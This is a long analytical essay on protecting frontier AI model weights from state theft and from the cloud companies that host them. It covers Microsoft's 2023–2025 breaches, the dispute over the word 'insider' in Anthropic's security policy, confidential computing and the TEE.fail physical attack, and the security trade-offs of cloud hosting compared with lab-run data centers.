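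Nitro also cannot stop a thief who logs in as the customer. If a state steals the login of an Anthropic engineer who can read the weights, the servers will treat the thief's requests as Anthropic's. Amazon says customers should be able to lock AI data away from their own staff as well, and it sells isolated environments called Nitro Enclaves for sensitive data. But the lab has to set these up and decide who may do what, and it is responsible for any mistakes it makes.

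Bedrock is Amazon's service for selling access to AI models. AWS explains in *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* that the models run in an account that Bedrock owns and that their makers cannot enter. AWS also built the system to keep its own operators away from customer data. A lab that sells a model this way controls none of the layers around that copy of the weights, so that copy's security depends almost entirely on Amazon.

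A company can also use Nitro outside Amazon's buildings, through an AWS product called Outposts that puts Nitro-based servers in the customer's own facility. The company can therefore control the building and still use Amazon's server platform. However, AWS describes Outposts as a way to run ordinary computing, storage and databases, not to train frontier models.

### How one stolen key opened Exchange Online

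The best-documented failure at a hyperscaler is the 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. When a user logs in to such a service, an identity system issues a token signed with a secret key. The mail service then checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who has the key can therefore make valid-looking tokens for other people's accounts.

A hacking group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained such a key. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage, and had not yet automated it. The key should not have worked for business or government mailboxes, but it did because of a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens. With the key and the flaw, the group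 could open essentially any Exchange Online account.

The Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 affected organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On June 15, 2023, its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail, and the next day an alert they had written went off. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. British victims didn't have the detailed logs, which made it harder for their government to check what Microsoft told it.

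The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, including that they used a quantum computer or that an insider stole it, but still didn't know the answer by the end of the Board's review. In September 2023 it published a likely explanation. It soon realized it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but didn't correct it until March 2024. The Board also found that other large cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or exposed this kind of attack.

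Microsoft closed this hole quickly. It canceled the stolen key on June 24, and by July 3 it had repaired the flaw, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. It later stopped charging extra for detailed logs, and in November 2023 it announced a broader program, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, reported seeing "significant effort" at Microsoft to remove outdated technology and improve basic security. Joyce sat on the Board and had no obvious reason to flatter the company, but outsiders can see Microsoft's effort more easily than its results.

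Nitro's main protection, which keeps the cloud company's own staff away from customers' data, would not have stopped this attack. The hackers didn't need to log in to a server as an administrator, because their forged tokens made them look like ordinary users.

### Microsoft's own mailboxes

The Board was still at work when Microsoft found another state attacker in its systems. On January 12, 2024, Microsoft's security team detected a group called Midnight Blizzard in its corporate email. The US government attributes the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* traces the break-in to an old test account. The hackers got in by password spraying, which means trying common passwords on many accounts.

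Microsoft (2024) reported in March that the group had used information from the stolen email to reach some of the company's source code and internal systems. Some messages contained passwords or other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. The US cyber defense agency CISA then issued an emergency directive, *ED 24-02* (2024), because the hackers had also taken correspondence between federal agencies and Microsoft. As of March, Microsoft had found no evidence that the hackers had broken into the systems it runs for customers.

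The barrier between the hyperscaler's offices and its customers' systems apparently held, which counts in its favor. But the intrusion also weakens the argument that a host's size makes it more secure. A very large company has more old accounts to lose track of, and an expensive security team did not stop hackers from guessing the password to one of them. Staff email at a lab's host could itself be valuable to hackers targeting the lab, since it might contain network diagrams, repair schedules or the names of the people who work on the lab's machines.

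### The servers that customers ran themselves

In July 2025, state attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) states that the flaws affected only customers that ran the software on their own servers, not those that used SharePoint Online, the cloud version. Southern Methodist University in Texas, which used the cloud version, told its staff in *Microsoft SharePoint Vulnerability* (2025) that it was unaffected.

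Microsoft named two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, among the attackers in *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). On July 18, a third group based in China began using the flaws to install ransomware. The first attempts may date from July 7, and Microsoft's July 8 update only partly fixed the problem. SharePoint 2016 customers did not get a complete fix until July 21.

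Besides installing the fix, each owner had to replace the servers' cryptographic keys and restart the web server software, because the attackers had been stealing the keys and might use them to get back in. CISA told owners who could not turn on a recommended scanning feature to take their public-facing servers offline until a fix was available, according to *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025).

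Microsoft said that the SharePoint flaws did not affect SharePoint Online, so the case, which people who favor the cloud often use as an example, does not show that faster patching protected cloud customers. Microsoft also wrote both the faulty software and the incomplete first fix. An organization that runs its own servers still depends on its suppliers' code, and it has to do the repairs itself.

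### One failure for everyone

A security failure at a cloud company can affect all its customers at once, but the company can also fix the problem for all of them. Attackers stole keys in both the Exchange Online and SharePoint cases. The Exchange Online key could open accounts all over the world, and Microsoft ended its use for everyone by canceling it once. Keys taken from a SharePoint server belonged to one customer's installation, so each theft did less damage, but every victim had to find and fix the problem.

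An example with invented numbers shows why people can disagree about this trade-off. Suppose five labs run their own servers, and each has a 5% chance per year of losing its model to a state. If they all move to one cloud, there is a 1% chance per year of a failure that exposes all five models. Each lab is five times less likely to lose its model in the cloud. But the chance that all five lose their models in the same year is 1% in the cloud, compared with about 3 in 10 million on their own servers if the thefts are independent. The SharePoint case suggests that they might not be, because organizations that run their own servers often use the same software.

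With these numbers, a lab that cares only about its own model should choose the cloud, while a government that worries about a rival getting every frontier model might prefer to spread them out. The Board also warned that clouds attract state attackers because one break-in can give access to many customers. This matters less for a frontier lab than for, say, a university, because a state would want the lab's model wherever it was hosted.

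### From office software to AI clusters

Stored model weights are easier to defend than a mailbox because a lab can keep them off the public internet and limit outgoing data. An email service has to send data to people all over the internet, and even a few stolen messages can be very valuable.

Identity systems are a common weakness, though. In a cloud, they control who can start a machine or read a stored file, including model weights. The security company Wiz concluded that the stolen Microsoft key could sign tokens for many kinds of applications, far more than Microsoft first reported. A similar key for a system that controls access to an AI cluster would be at least as dangerous. Microsoft's consumer login system was more than 20 years old. AI clusters have fewer such legacy systems, but companies are building the clusters quickly and with new hardware that attackers have had less time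 to test in public.

The record is also mostly about Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board rated other cloud companies' login systems above Microsoft's, but it relied largely on what those companies told it in meetings. Amazon and Google may well protect logins better, but outsiders have not been able to examine their failures as closely.

Comparing the number of public incidents would not settle the matter either, because the public record probably understates the risk of clouds relative to servers that customers run themselves. A company that sells software for customers to run has to announce a serious flaw so that customers can install the fix. The Board pointed out that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws they can fix without their customers' help.

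The case for trusting hyperscalers' security does not automatically apply to neoclouds. A company that is a few years old has not had two decades of state attacks to learn from, and it may buy much of its server platform from others. It may still have excellent security, but a lab would have to verify that for each host.

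## Can a lab keep its weights from the company that hosts them?

Most of a hyperscaler's defenses are designed to stop outsiders and individual employees. They offer less protection against the company itself, or against someone senior enough to change the rules. Three of Anthropic's hosts are also its competitors, and a state could recruit the right people at any host without the company's leaders knowing.

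In late 2025 this problem led to a public argument about what one word in Anthropic's safety policy meant, and about whether a lab can protect its weights from anyone with physical access to the machine.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) appeared in November of that year. "RSP" stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reasoned as follows:

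1. A lab's weights are at most as safe as the companies that host them.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold copies of Claude's weights in many ordinary data centers.
3. A senior executive at any of these companies could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic had promised to be well protected against corporate espionage teams.

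He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise.

Habryka inferred from the large number of cloud regions where Claude is available that the hosts held copies of the weights. Anthropic later confirmed part of this in its February 2026 risk report, which lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds among the places that offer Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic keeps that model under the stricter protections Habryka was writing about. The report does not show how many buildings hold a copy.

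Habryka doubted that Anthropic had cameras in its hosts' buildings or entry logs that the hosts could not alter. Even with cameras, Anthropic would have to trust the host about where each machine was. A host could change a log, or secretly substitute a different machine when Anthropic asked for a new one.

Habryka's most important claim is that physical access is enough to extract the weights, but he had little direct evidence for it. He pointed to the long history of successful attacks on machines that the attacker could open. He also cited a paper that Anthropic had published five months earlier with Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. The paper describes how a host could run a model without being able to read it, and Habryka took this as a sign that Anthropic's hosts were not yet running its models this way. That is a reasonable guess, but companies publish designs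 for many reasons, and outsiders do not know what the hosts had installed.

One commenter objected that AWS's Nitro servers give Amazon's staff no way to reach customer data, even if they can enter the server hall. But the outside review of Nitro did not cover physical attacks on the hardware, so it does not show whether staff in the server hall could reach the data that way.

The claim that weights are at most as safe as their host can also be challenged, because it assumes the host can read what its machines process. If confidential computing worked against someone with physical access, the claim would be false even if every host were dishonest.

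### Who counts as an insider

The dispute was over version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025. In it, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For its more dangerous models, Anthropic promised to meet a standard called ASL-3, under which it would be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. The attackers covered included corporate espionage teams, criminal hackers and Anthropic's own employees.

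Under the policy, Anthropic did not promise to stop attacks by state programs that specifically targeted it or by about ten non-state groups with resources comparable to a state's. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied to Habryka that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions. In a later email, he wrote that the standard's exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. The two replies are compatible because a standard can apply in every cloud without covering sophisticated insiders in any of them.

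Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said that the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He thought it natural to count people at a partner company as insiders if they had authorized access, and cited a definition on CISA's website in support. Habryka replied that everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100.

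Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights. He was thinking only of people with permission to access the weights themselves, but Anthropic's policy referred to access to the *systems* that process them. He had asked around and still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded it that way.

Most of a host's technicians and managers can reach the machines but have no permission to access the weights, so Anthropic's promise to protect its weights did cover them under Karnofsky's narrower definition. He guessed that these staff would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but said he was not personally confident of that.

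| Who is a "sophisticated insider"? | Whom this excludes at the hosts | Was Anthropic keeping its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to the systems, whoever employs them | Executives and many technicians | Yes, but the promise leaves out the people best placed to take the weights |
| Anyone with permission to access the weights | Probably a few people | Only if the rest of the host's staff cannot extract the weights |
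| Anthropic's own staff only | Nobody | Only if nobody at the host can extract the weights |

Anthropic's explanation of the exclusion somewhat supports Habryka's interpretation. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model does not significantly affect the risk. It probably would not have written "employees" if it had been thinking of executives and technicians at three hyperscalers. Anthropic added that dangerous people were more likely to get around a model's safeguards with a clever prompt than to steal its weights.

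Habryka has the better argument about the wording, but the wording matters little for theft by a state. Anthropic had openly excluded state programs that targeted it and insiders working for a state, so it never promised that a foreign intelligence service could not get the weights by recruiting an Amazon technician. Whether the technician could extract them is a technical question that doesn't depend on how "insider" is defined.

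### Would a host try it?

Habryka did not expect a theft. He put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had a team capable of one at about 50%. He thought there was about a 6% chance that, within the next year, any of them would consider trying to steal a competitor's weights worth the risk. He compared the likely scandal to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which was also a very bad idea for the company.

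Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was anywhere near its current capabilities. A critic on Twitter added that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain, and that its executives could go to prison. Habryka replied that these incentives might change if much of a company's share price came to depend on having the best model.

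He didn't think Anthropic was being especially reckless. He wanted the policy to match what readers would understand by it, and suggested that Anthropic write an explicit exception for its major hosts. In a postscript, he was more worried about Microsoft, which had just announced that it would host Claude. He suspected that outsiders could break into its data centers more easily than Amazon's or Google's, but stressed that he was not confident. Microsoft's known failures involved email and login systems, so they are only indirect evidence about the security of its data centers.

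A lab still has reason to worry about physical access at Amazon even though the company is unlikely to steal its own customer's weights, because a foreign intelligence service could try to. An intelligence service has no cloud business to lose, and its officers are unlikely to end up in an American prison. It also doesn't need an executive's approval, though without that approval its recruits would have to get past Amazon's guards and supervisors.

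### How Anthropic's policy treats hosts now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping fixed lists of required controls that it had found too rigid. The old version required the company to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has no such requirement. The closest provision requires one of Anthropic's officers to check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy.

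In the new policy, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or automate the work of large research teams. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. If Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were all bound by a credible shared safety regime, Anthropic could presumably stop planning for either company to steal its weights, although their staff would have the same physical access as before.

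Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 repeats the disputed definition of "insider" in a footnote without clarifying it. Anthropic still aims to stop corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders. It acknowledges that stopping those insiders, or state attackers with new methods, would take more investment in security than it has made.

The report lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to the weights, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. Most restrict people who gain access through Anthropic's own accounts and devices. They would do little to stop a technician who opens a machine, and a host that runs the network equipment might be able to remove the limits on outgoing data.

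*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the next report, describes the same exclusions and Anthropic's view that no frontier lab can currently stop such attackers. Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is not equally mature. Each new provider adds guards, technicians and administrators whom Anthropic did not hire.

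Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists the company's public goals. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers and for "platform security", because its own data centers and "bare-metal" deployments are growing. On a bare-metal machine, the lab runs its software directly on the hardware, without the host's virtualization layer, so it controls more of the software and has more of it to secure. The new goals are part of a broad program of improvements, most of which Anthropic aims to complete by July 1, 2027.

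Anthropic has also built prototypes to test how its work would run on networks cut off from the outside world. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it put off the matching physical security measures to do other work first. This isolation protects the weights much better from remote hackers than from someone in the building.

### How confidential computing is supposed to work

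Confidential computing should let a lab keep its weights secret without having to trust its host. The host can still control the land, building, machines, network, daily operation and most of the software. The lab needs to control the key that decrypts the weights and have a say over exactly which program may use it.

The paper Habryka cited, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), describes a design for running a trained model this way. It assumes that the attacker controls everything outside a protected area in the hardware, including the operating system, the network and the storage. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The process works like this:

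1. The lab encrypts the weights. It can then keep the encrypted file in the host's ordinary cloud storage, because the file is useless without the key.
2. The host starts a small loading program in the protected area of one of its servers. The program contains no secrets. The hardware stops the operating system from reading the area's memory and disables the tools that engineers normally use to inspect a running program.
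3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a secret key of its own. This signed statement is the attestation. It also includes a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the protected area can read.
4. The lab's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the lab approved. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key and sends it back. The host carries this message but cannot read it.
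5. The loading program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.

If the host changed the program to save a copy of the weights, the fingerprint would change and the key server would not release the key. If the host substituted an unprotected machine, as Habryka feared, that machine could not produce a valid signature. The scheme therefore depends on nobody being able to forge an attestation.

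### Where a lab can get it wrong

The steps above are simplest on a server's main processor, but large models run on accelerators, which are separate devices. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have a protected area of their own. The main processor can decrypt the weights in its own protected area, encrypt them again and send them to the accelerator. Other accelerators have no protected area, so the weights travel to them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is "not airtight". Their design also omits the connections between accelerators, although a frontier model needs many accelerators working together. A lab has to protect those connections separately, as the SL5 draft would require.

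The location of the key server matters just as much. The most convenient choice is the host's own key management service, which already works with the rest of its cloud. But then the host has both the encrypted weights and physical access to the system that can decrypt them, so the lab has to trust the host again. A hacker who takes over the lab's administrator account could also get permission to decrypt the weights by changing one setting.

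A lab can avoid this by running a key server on its own premises, if it can build one that is secure enough. For SL4 and SL5, RAND goes further and recommends that the lab generate and keep the key inside the protected area. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest connecting the key server only when a machine needs to load the weights.

The lab also has to know what the loading program does. If the host builds the program from source code, the lab cannot be sure that nothing was added during the build. One solution is for both companies to build it separately, using a process that always produces an identical file, and compare the results. The lab must also withdraw approval from old versions, or an attacker could start one with a known flaw and receive the key.

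The design covers running a finished model but not training it. A lab that trains on a host's machines without confidential computing, and adds it only when it starts serving customers, has already exposed the unencrypted weights to that host.

### What Nvidia's design leaves out

Nvidia publishes a list of the threats its version of confidential computing does and does not address, in Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*. Applied to someone at a host, it looks like this:

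| What the person might do | Does the design protect the weights? |
|---|---|
| Read a protected machine's memory as an administrator | Yes |
| Copy the weights from a disk | Yes, because the copy is encrypted |
| Attach standard debugging tools | Yes |
| Exploit a bug in the code that runs the model | No |
| Take over the account of whoever administers attestation or key release | No |
| Deduce secrets from side channels, such as timing or power use | No |
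| Physically attack the hardware | No |

The protections in this list are valuable against states. Many state attacks start with a stolen login, and a hacker who took over a host's administrator account still couldn't read the weights. Nor could an administrator bribed by a foreign intelligence service, as long as they didn't physically tamper with the hardware.

For a lab that distrusts its host, the exclusion of physical attacks matters most, because nobody has better physical access to the machines than the host. Nvidia also points out that whoever operates the machines can still switch them off, block the network or refuse to start the model.

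### A thousand dollars of equipment

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated a physical attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, they built a device that observes the traffic between a server's main processor and its memory, and they could recover secret keys from that traffic. The device costs less than $1,000 if built from off-the-shelf parts.

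The TEE.fail attack defeated Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the protections that Intel and AMD sell for shielding a whole virtual machine from its host. It worked even with an extra AMD safeguard called Ciphertext Hiding. Two other recent attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on servers with the newer DDR5, so buying newer servers did not solve the problem.

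The attack also defeated Nvidia's protection for accelerators, even though the researchers had not tapped the accelerator's own memory. Nvidia's trust checks start from a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. An attacker who steals keys from that processor can make an AI workload appear protected when it isn't.

If an attacker can forge an attestation, the lab's key server cannot distinguish a protected machine from an unprotected one and may send the key to either. The host already stores the encrypted weights, so it needs only the key to read them. Spreading a large model over many accelerators doesn't protect it either, because a thief with the key can decrypt the whole file at once.

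SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both published advisories, but said their products are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access. They had said the same about the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks. The reply is fair in that Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes these products as meant to protect against attackers with full control of a system's software, and the researchers attacked the hardware. But customers had been using the products to train proprietary AI models on servers they did not control, and some may have believed the products protected them from the servers' owners.

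The attack would presumably be harder in a data center than on the researchers' servers, because a thief would have to get a device into a machine and avoid guards, cameras and colleagues. The researchers also targeted Intel, AMD and Nvidia products, while Anthropic runs many of its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which may be easier or harder to attack.

A lab can make a forged attestation less useful by releasing decryption keys only to specific machines and investigating requests that come at odd times. This would stop a thief who had extracted an attestation key from a server bought elsewhere. It would be less effective against the host, which has those machines in its building and knows when the lab expects a new one to start.

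Habryka's technical claim therefore had more support than his evidence in November 2025 might suggest. TEE.fail had appeared weeks earlier, and it broke protections designed for customers who do not trust their cloud provider. Anyone who claims that Claude's weights were safe from Amazon and Google has to explain what would have stopped a similar attack there. TEE.fail does not prove that someone could have extracted the weights, since the public does not know how those companies' machines were set up.

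### Why it matters who guards the room

A state could easily pay $1,000 for equipment, so the hard part of such an attack is getting into the building and having enough time alone with a machine. As long as such access is enough to defeat the hardware, the safety of the weights depends on how well the host guards the building, escorts visitors and chooses technicians. A lab that leases a hall but lets the landlord's contractors repair the servers therefore has the same problem as an ordinary cloud customer.

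A lab can better protect its weights from a host without moving its models. It could negotiate for a separate cage for its servers, cameras that send footage to the lab, or a rule that no technician opens a server unless a lab employee is present. It could also restrict its most valuable models to hosts that accept such terms. This would reduce sales for a lab like Anthropic, which offers its leading models through three hyperscalers whose customers expect to find them there.

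Better hardware would help labs keep their weights from the companies that host them. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked the use of confidential computing to protect components such as model weights as the field's fourth most important task, and a tamper-proof hardware module for the weights as its eighth. Both still needed work in 2026. Intel's and AMD's position on physical attacks suggests that labs may have to demand this protection, and pay for it, before chipmakers build it into ordinary servers.

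If such hardware arrived and survived years of attempts to break it, a lab could run its best model in a competitor's building, or at a new neocloud with weak physical security, with much less fear that someone there would copy the weights. It could choose its hosts mainly for price, capacity and reliability. But it would have to trust the chipmaker more, because anyone who stole the chipmaker's signing keys or altered its designs might be able to reach the weights at every host at once.

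## Does a lab's own site make theft by a state harder or easier?

As long as someone with enough time alone at a server can defeat its protections, the safety of model weights depends on who works in the building and who supervises them. A lab can change both by moving to its own site, but it then has to staff and supervise the site itself, which hyperscalers have practiced for two decades, or hire a younger company to do it.

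### Four places to keep a model

A lab can run a model in an ordinary hyperscaler region, on a campus a hyperscaler reserves for it, at a leased site a partner operates, or at a site it operates itself.

| | Hyperscaler region | Dedicated hyperscaler campus | Leased site run by a partner | Site the lab runs itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab controls | Top layer of software | Top layer of software | Most of the software, the choice of chips, and whatever the lease says about the building | Machines, network, daily operation and software, plus the building if it owns it |
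| Other customers | Yes | No | Usually no | No, unless the lab rents out space |
| Who can open a server | The hyperscaler's staff and contractors | The hyperscaler's staff and contractors | The partner's staff and the chip supplier's technicians | The lab's staff and the chip supplier's technicians |
| Practice against states | Long | Long | Usually short | Short |
| Can the lab shape the building? | No | Yes, if it asks early | Yes, if it signs early | Yes |
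| Example | Google Cloud for Anthropic | Project Rainier for Anthropic | Theseus for Anthropic | Colossus II for xAI |

A lab that moves from an ordinary cloud region to a dedicated campus no longer shares the site with other customers, but the cloud provider still employs everyone who can open a server. Most of what labs call their own data centers belongs in the third column. Partners run the Anthropic Direct sites, so Anthropic has in effect replaced Amazon's technicians there with those of a smaller company. Unless the lease lets Anthropic vet and supervise those technicians, this is probably the weakest of the four arrangements against theft by a state.

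A lab that leases a data center gets most of the security benefits of ownership if its own employees guard the site and repair the machines. The Baltimore Star relayed in June 2026 that Anthropic plans to operate its leased data centers itself. Whether it carries out that plan matters much more for security than whether it ever owns a data center.

### Who would have to act

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft for labs and do not say how a lab should divide the work with a landlord or operator, so the division below is based on who controls each layer at a leased site.

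| SL5 requirement | Who has to do most of it | Whose help they need |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed and shielded enclosure, protected cable routes | Landlord, during construction | Lab, to specify it before the drawings are final |
| Guards, two-door entry, alarms | Operator | Lab, to set the rules and check them |
| Vetting and the two-person rule | Lab and operator, each for its own staff | Government, for deeper background checks |
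| Isolated network and weight enclaves | Lab | Operator, to give up remote maintenance from outside |
| Cap on outgoing data | Lab | Operator, if it runs the network equipment |
| Signed code | Lab | Chipmaker, for accelerators that refuse unsigned code |
| Double encryption between sites | Lab | Government, for the strongest devices |
| Memory isolation, attestation, tamper protection | Chipmaker, years before delivery | Lab, to ask early enough |
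| Inspection of equipment | Lab | Landlord, operator and chipmaker, for their own suppliers |

A lab that runs its site and owns the building takes over the operator's and the landlord's tasks, but not the chipmaker's or the government's. For instance, only the US government and its contractors can buy encryption devices certified to the National Security Agency's highest standard or use a program for making chips in trusted factories. Full ownership would therefore not bring a lab to SL5.

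The lab is responsible for several of the tasks in the table wherever it runs its models. It can sign its code and require two people to approve sensitive operations in Amazon's building as well as in its own, although Amazon might control some of the equipment that enforces these rules. A lab that hasn't taken these measures in the cloud would not become secure just by moving to its own site.

A lease also divides responsibility for security among companies. If the landlord runs the alarm system, the operator employs the guards and the lab sets the entry rules, each may assume that another is checking whether the guards respond in time. Thiergart and colleagues build on government controls that call for purchase contracts to name the party responsible for security. A hyperscaler has less of this problem because it employs most of these people itself.

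### What a lab can gain

The best argument for a lab's own site is that the lab can design security into the building. If it commits to a site before the building is designed, it can put shielding in the walls and place the enclaves where they are easiest to guard. Thiergart and colleagues want the land and layout to allow for several rings of protection, such as fences and controlled areas, so that guards are likely to notice an intruder well before they reach the server hall. A lab renting space in a finished hyperscaler building can't make these choices.

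Labs may not be using this opportunity, though. According to Dina, Macquarie and GIC will tailor each Theseus site to Anthropic's "compute needs". Dina adds that the announcement gave no locations, sizes or dates. A building tailored to computing needs has the right power and cooling, but its walls may be no more secure than those of an ordinary building.

Choosing the guards and technicians is nearly as valuable. At its own site, a lab can decide how thoroughly to vet people, whom to remove from the server hall and when to send a second person in with a repair technician. The lab also has the strongest reason to make these decisions well, because it loses the most if a state copies the weights. A landlord would at worst lose the lab as a tenant, and a 20-year lease might prevent that.

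But staffing a remote site with trusted people is hard. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of the SL5 Task Force, doubted that labs could get their best engineers to move to the desert. The people with physical access would probably be new local hires, whom the lab would know no better than a hyperscaler knows its own.

A site built for one lab can also be simpler. Thiergart argued in the same talk that every piece added to a system gives attackers another target, and that labs need to radically reduce complexity to reach SL5. A public cloud sells many services to customers with different needs and has to keep the software behind those services running. A lab that only trains and runs models could leave out most of that software.

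Having no other tenants protects a lab's own site less than one might expect. In a shared region, a state can rent machines under a false name and look for a way into its neighbors' machines, or send someone into the building as another customer's technician. But hyperscalers have worked hard to keep customers apart, and a lab can avoid sharing altogether by renting a dedicated campus from one. Owners also sometimes take in tenants, as SpaceX has done by renting out part of the Colossus sites to Anthropic.

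A lab's own site gives fewer companies access only when the lab runs it. At a partner-run site, separate companies may own the building, operate it and provide the chips, whereas Amazon owns and runs Project Rainier and designed its chips. A lab that moves from Project Rainier to a partner-run site may therefore expose its weights to more companies.

### How a new site can go wrong

Existing security standards don't give an inexperienced operator good guidance. FAI compared widely used standards with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It found that the standards were not written for such a site, so labs and operators either treat it like an ordinary data center or improvise their own controls. Hyperscalers face the same gap, but they have large security teams to design the missing controls.

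FAI pays particular attention to the management network, which administrators use to control the machines. Each server typically contains a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that can restart the server or change its firmware even when the main processor is off. An attacker who gets into the management network could spread from one machine to the whole cluster. Amazon spent years designing Nitro to keep its own administrators out of its servers. A lab that buys standard servers for its own data center has to secure these controllers itself or trust its operator to do it.

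Monitoring is harder too. FAI warns that methods for inspecting office network traffic may not cope with the huge volume of data that accelerators exchange during training. If guards or software raise an alarm, someone has to decide whether to stop the training run during the investigation. Stopping a run is expensive, so when the evidence is weak, a new team may hesitate longer than an experienced one.

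Labs are also in a hurry. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* describes Anthropic pushing its partners to speed up data centers covered by $530 billion of leasing deals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the same deals, shows capacity growing from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 15 in 2028, and puts the gain from each month saved at $1.3 billion, or about $43 million a day. At that rate, a security manager who wants to keep a hall closed for two weeks until the alarms work would have to justify giving up roughly $600 million.

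Data centers are known to open with unfinished security. SIA (2025), the trade association for companies that sell security equipment, lists "predictable failures" such as fences and sensors that don't work on opening day, which force the owner to rely on temporary measures. Other sites have facial recognition cameras mounted 18 feet up, or license plate readers at angles from which they cannot read a plate. Some owners discover only after the warranty ends that parts of the system are missing. SIA's members profit when owners spend more on design and equipment, but the failures it lists are specific and easy to check. Hyperscalers also build in a hurry, but they can reuse a design whose faults they have already found.

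Building a large campus also takes thousands of workers, most of them employed by subcontractors the lab doesn't know. There are no weights to steal during construction, but a worker can hide a listening device in a wall or a secret connection in a cable duct for later use. In the 1980s, the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after it found that Soviet builders had planted listening devices throughout the structure.

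Construction may also continue on the site after the lab moves its model weights there. OpenAI's leased campus in Ohio is due to open with only a tenth of its planned computing capacity, so builders could be working beside live server halls for years. The lab would need a secure boundary between the finished and unfinished parts, and would have to move it each time a new hall opened. Hyperscalers have the same problem when they expand a campus, but they can at least place a new customer in a finished building.

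A lab also has to vet each new supplier. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to review their suppliers for foreign ownership, among other things, which would presumably include GIC's share of Theseus. GIC invests for Singapore, a friendly country, and an investor doesn't need access to the server hall. But someone has to check that the contracts deny investors that access, for every new partner and at every new site.

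A lab's own campus is usually easy to find from planning records, satellite pictures and the lab's press releases, so a foreign intelligence agency knows where to look for technicians to recruit. In an ordinary cloud region, the agency would first have to learn which of many buildings held the model. The cloud's advantage here is modest, because a recruited employee could probably identify the building, and it disappears on a well-publicized hyperscaler campus like Project Rainier.

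### Could a hyperscaler build it to order?

The SL5 draft doesn't require a lab to own or operate the building. A hyperscaler could build a sealed hall for one lab, cut it off from the internet, limit the outgoing line and let the lab vet everyone who enters. Amazon has experience with comparable rules, having run separate cloud regions for classified US government work for more than a decade. Thiergart said hyperscalers, labs and the US government are among those who would have to work together to reach SL5.

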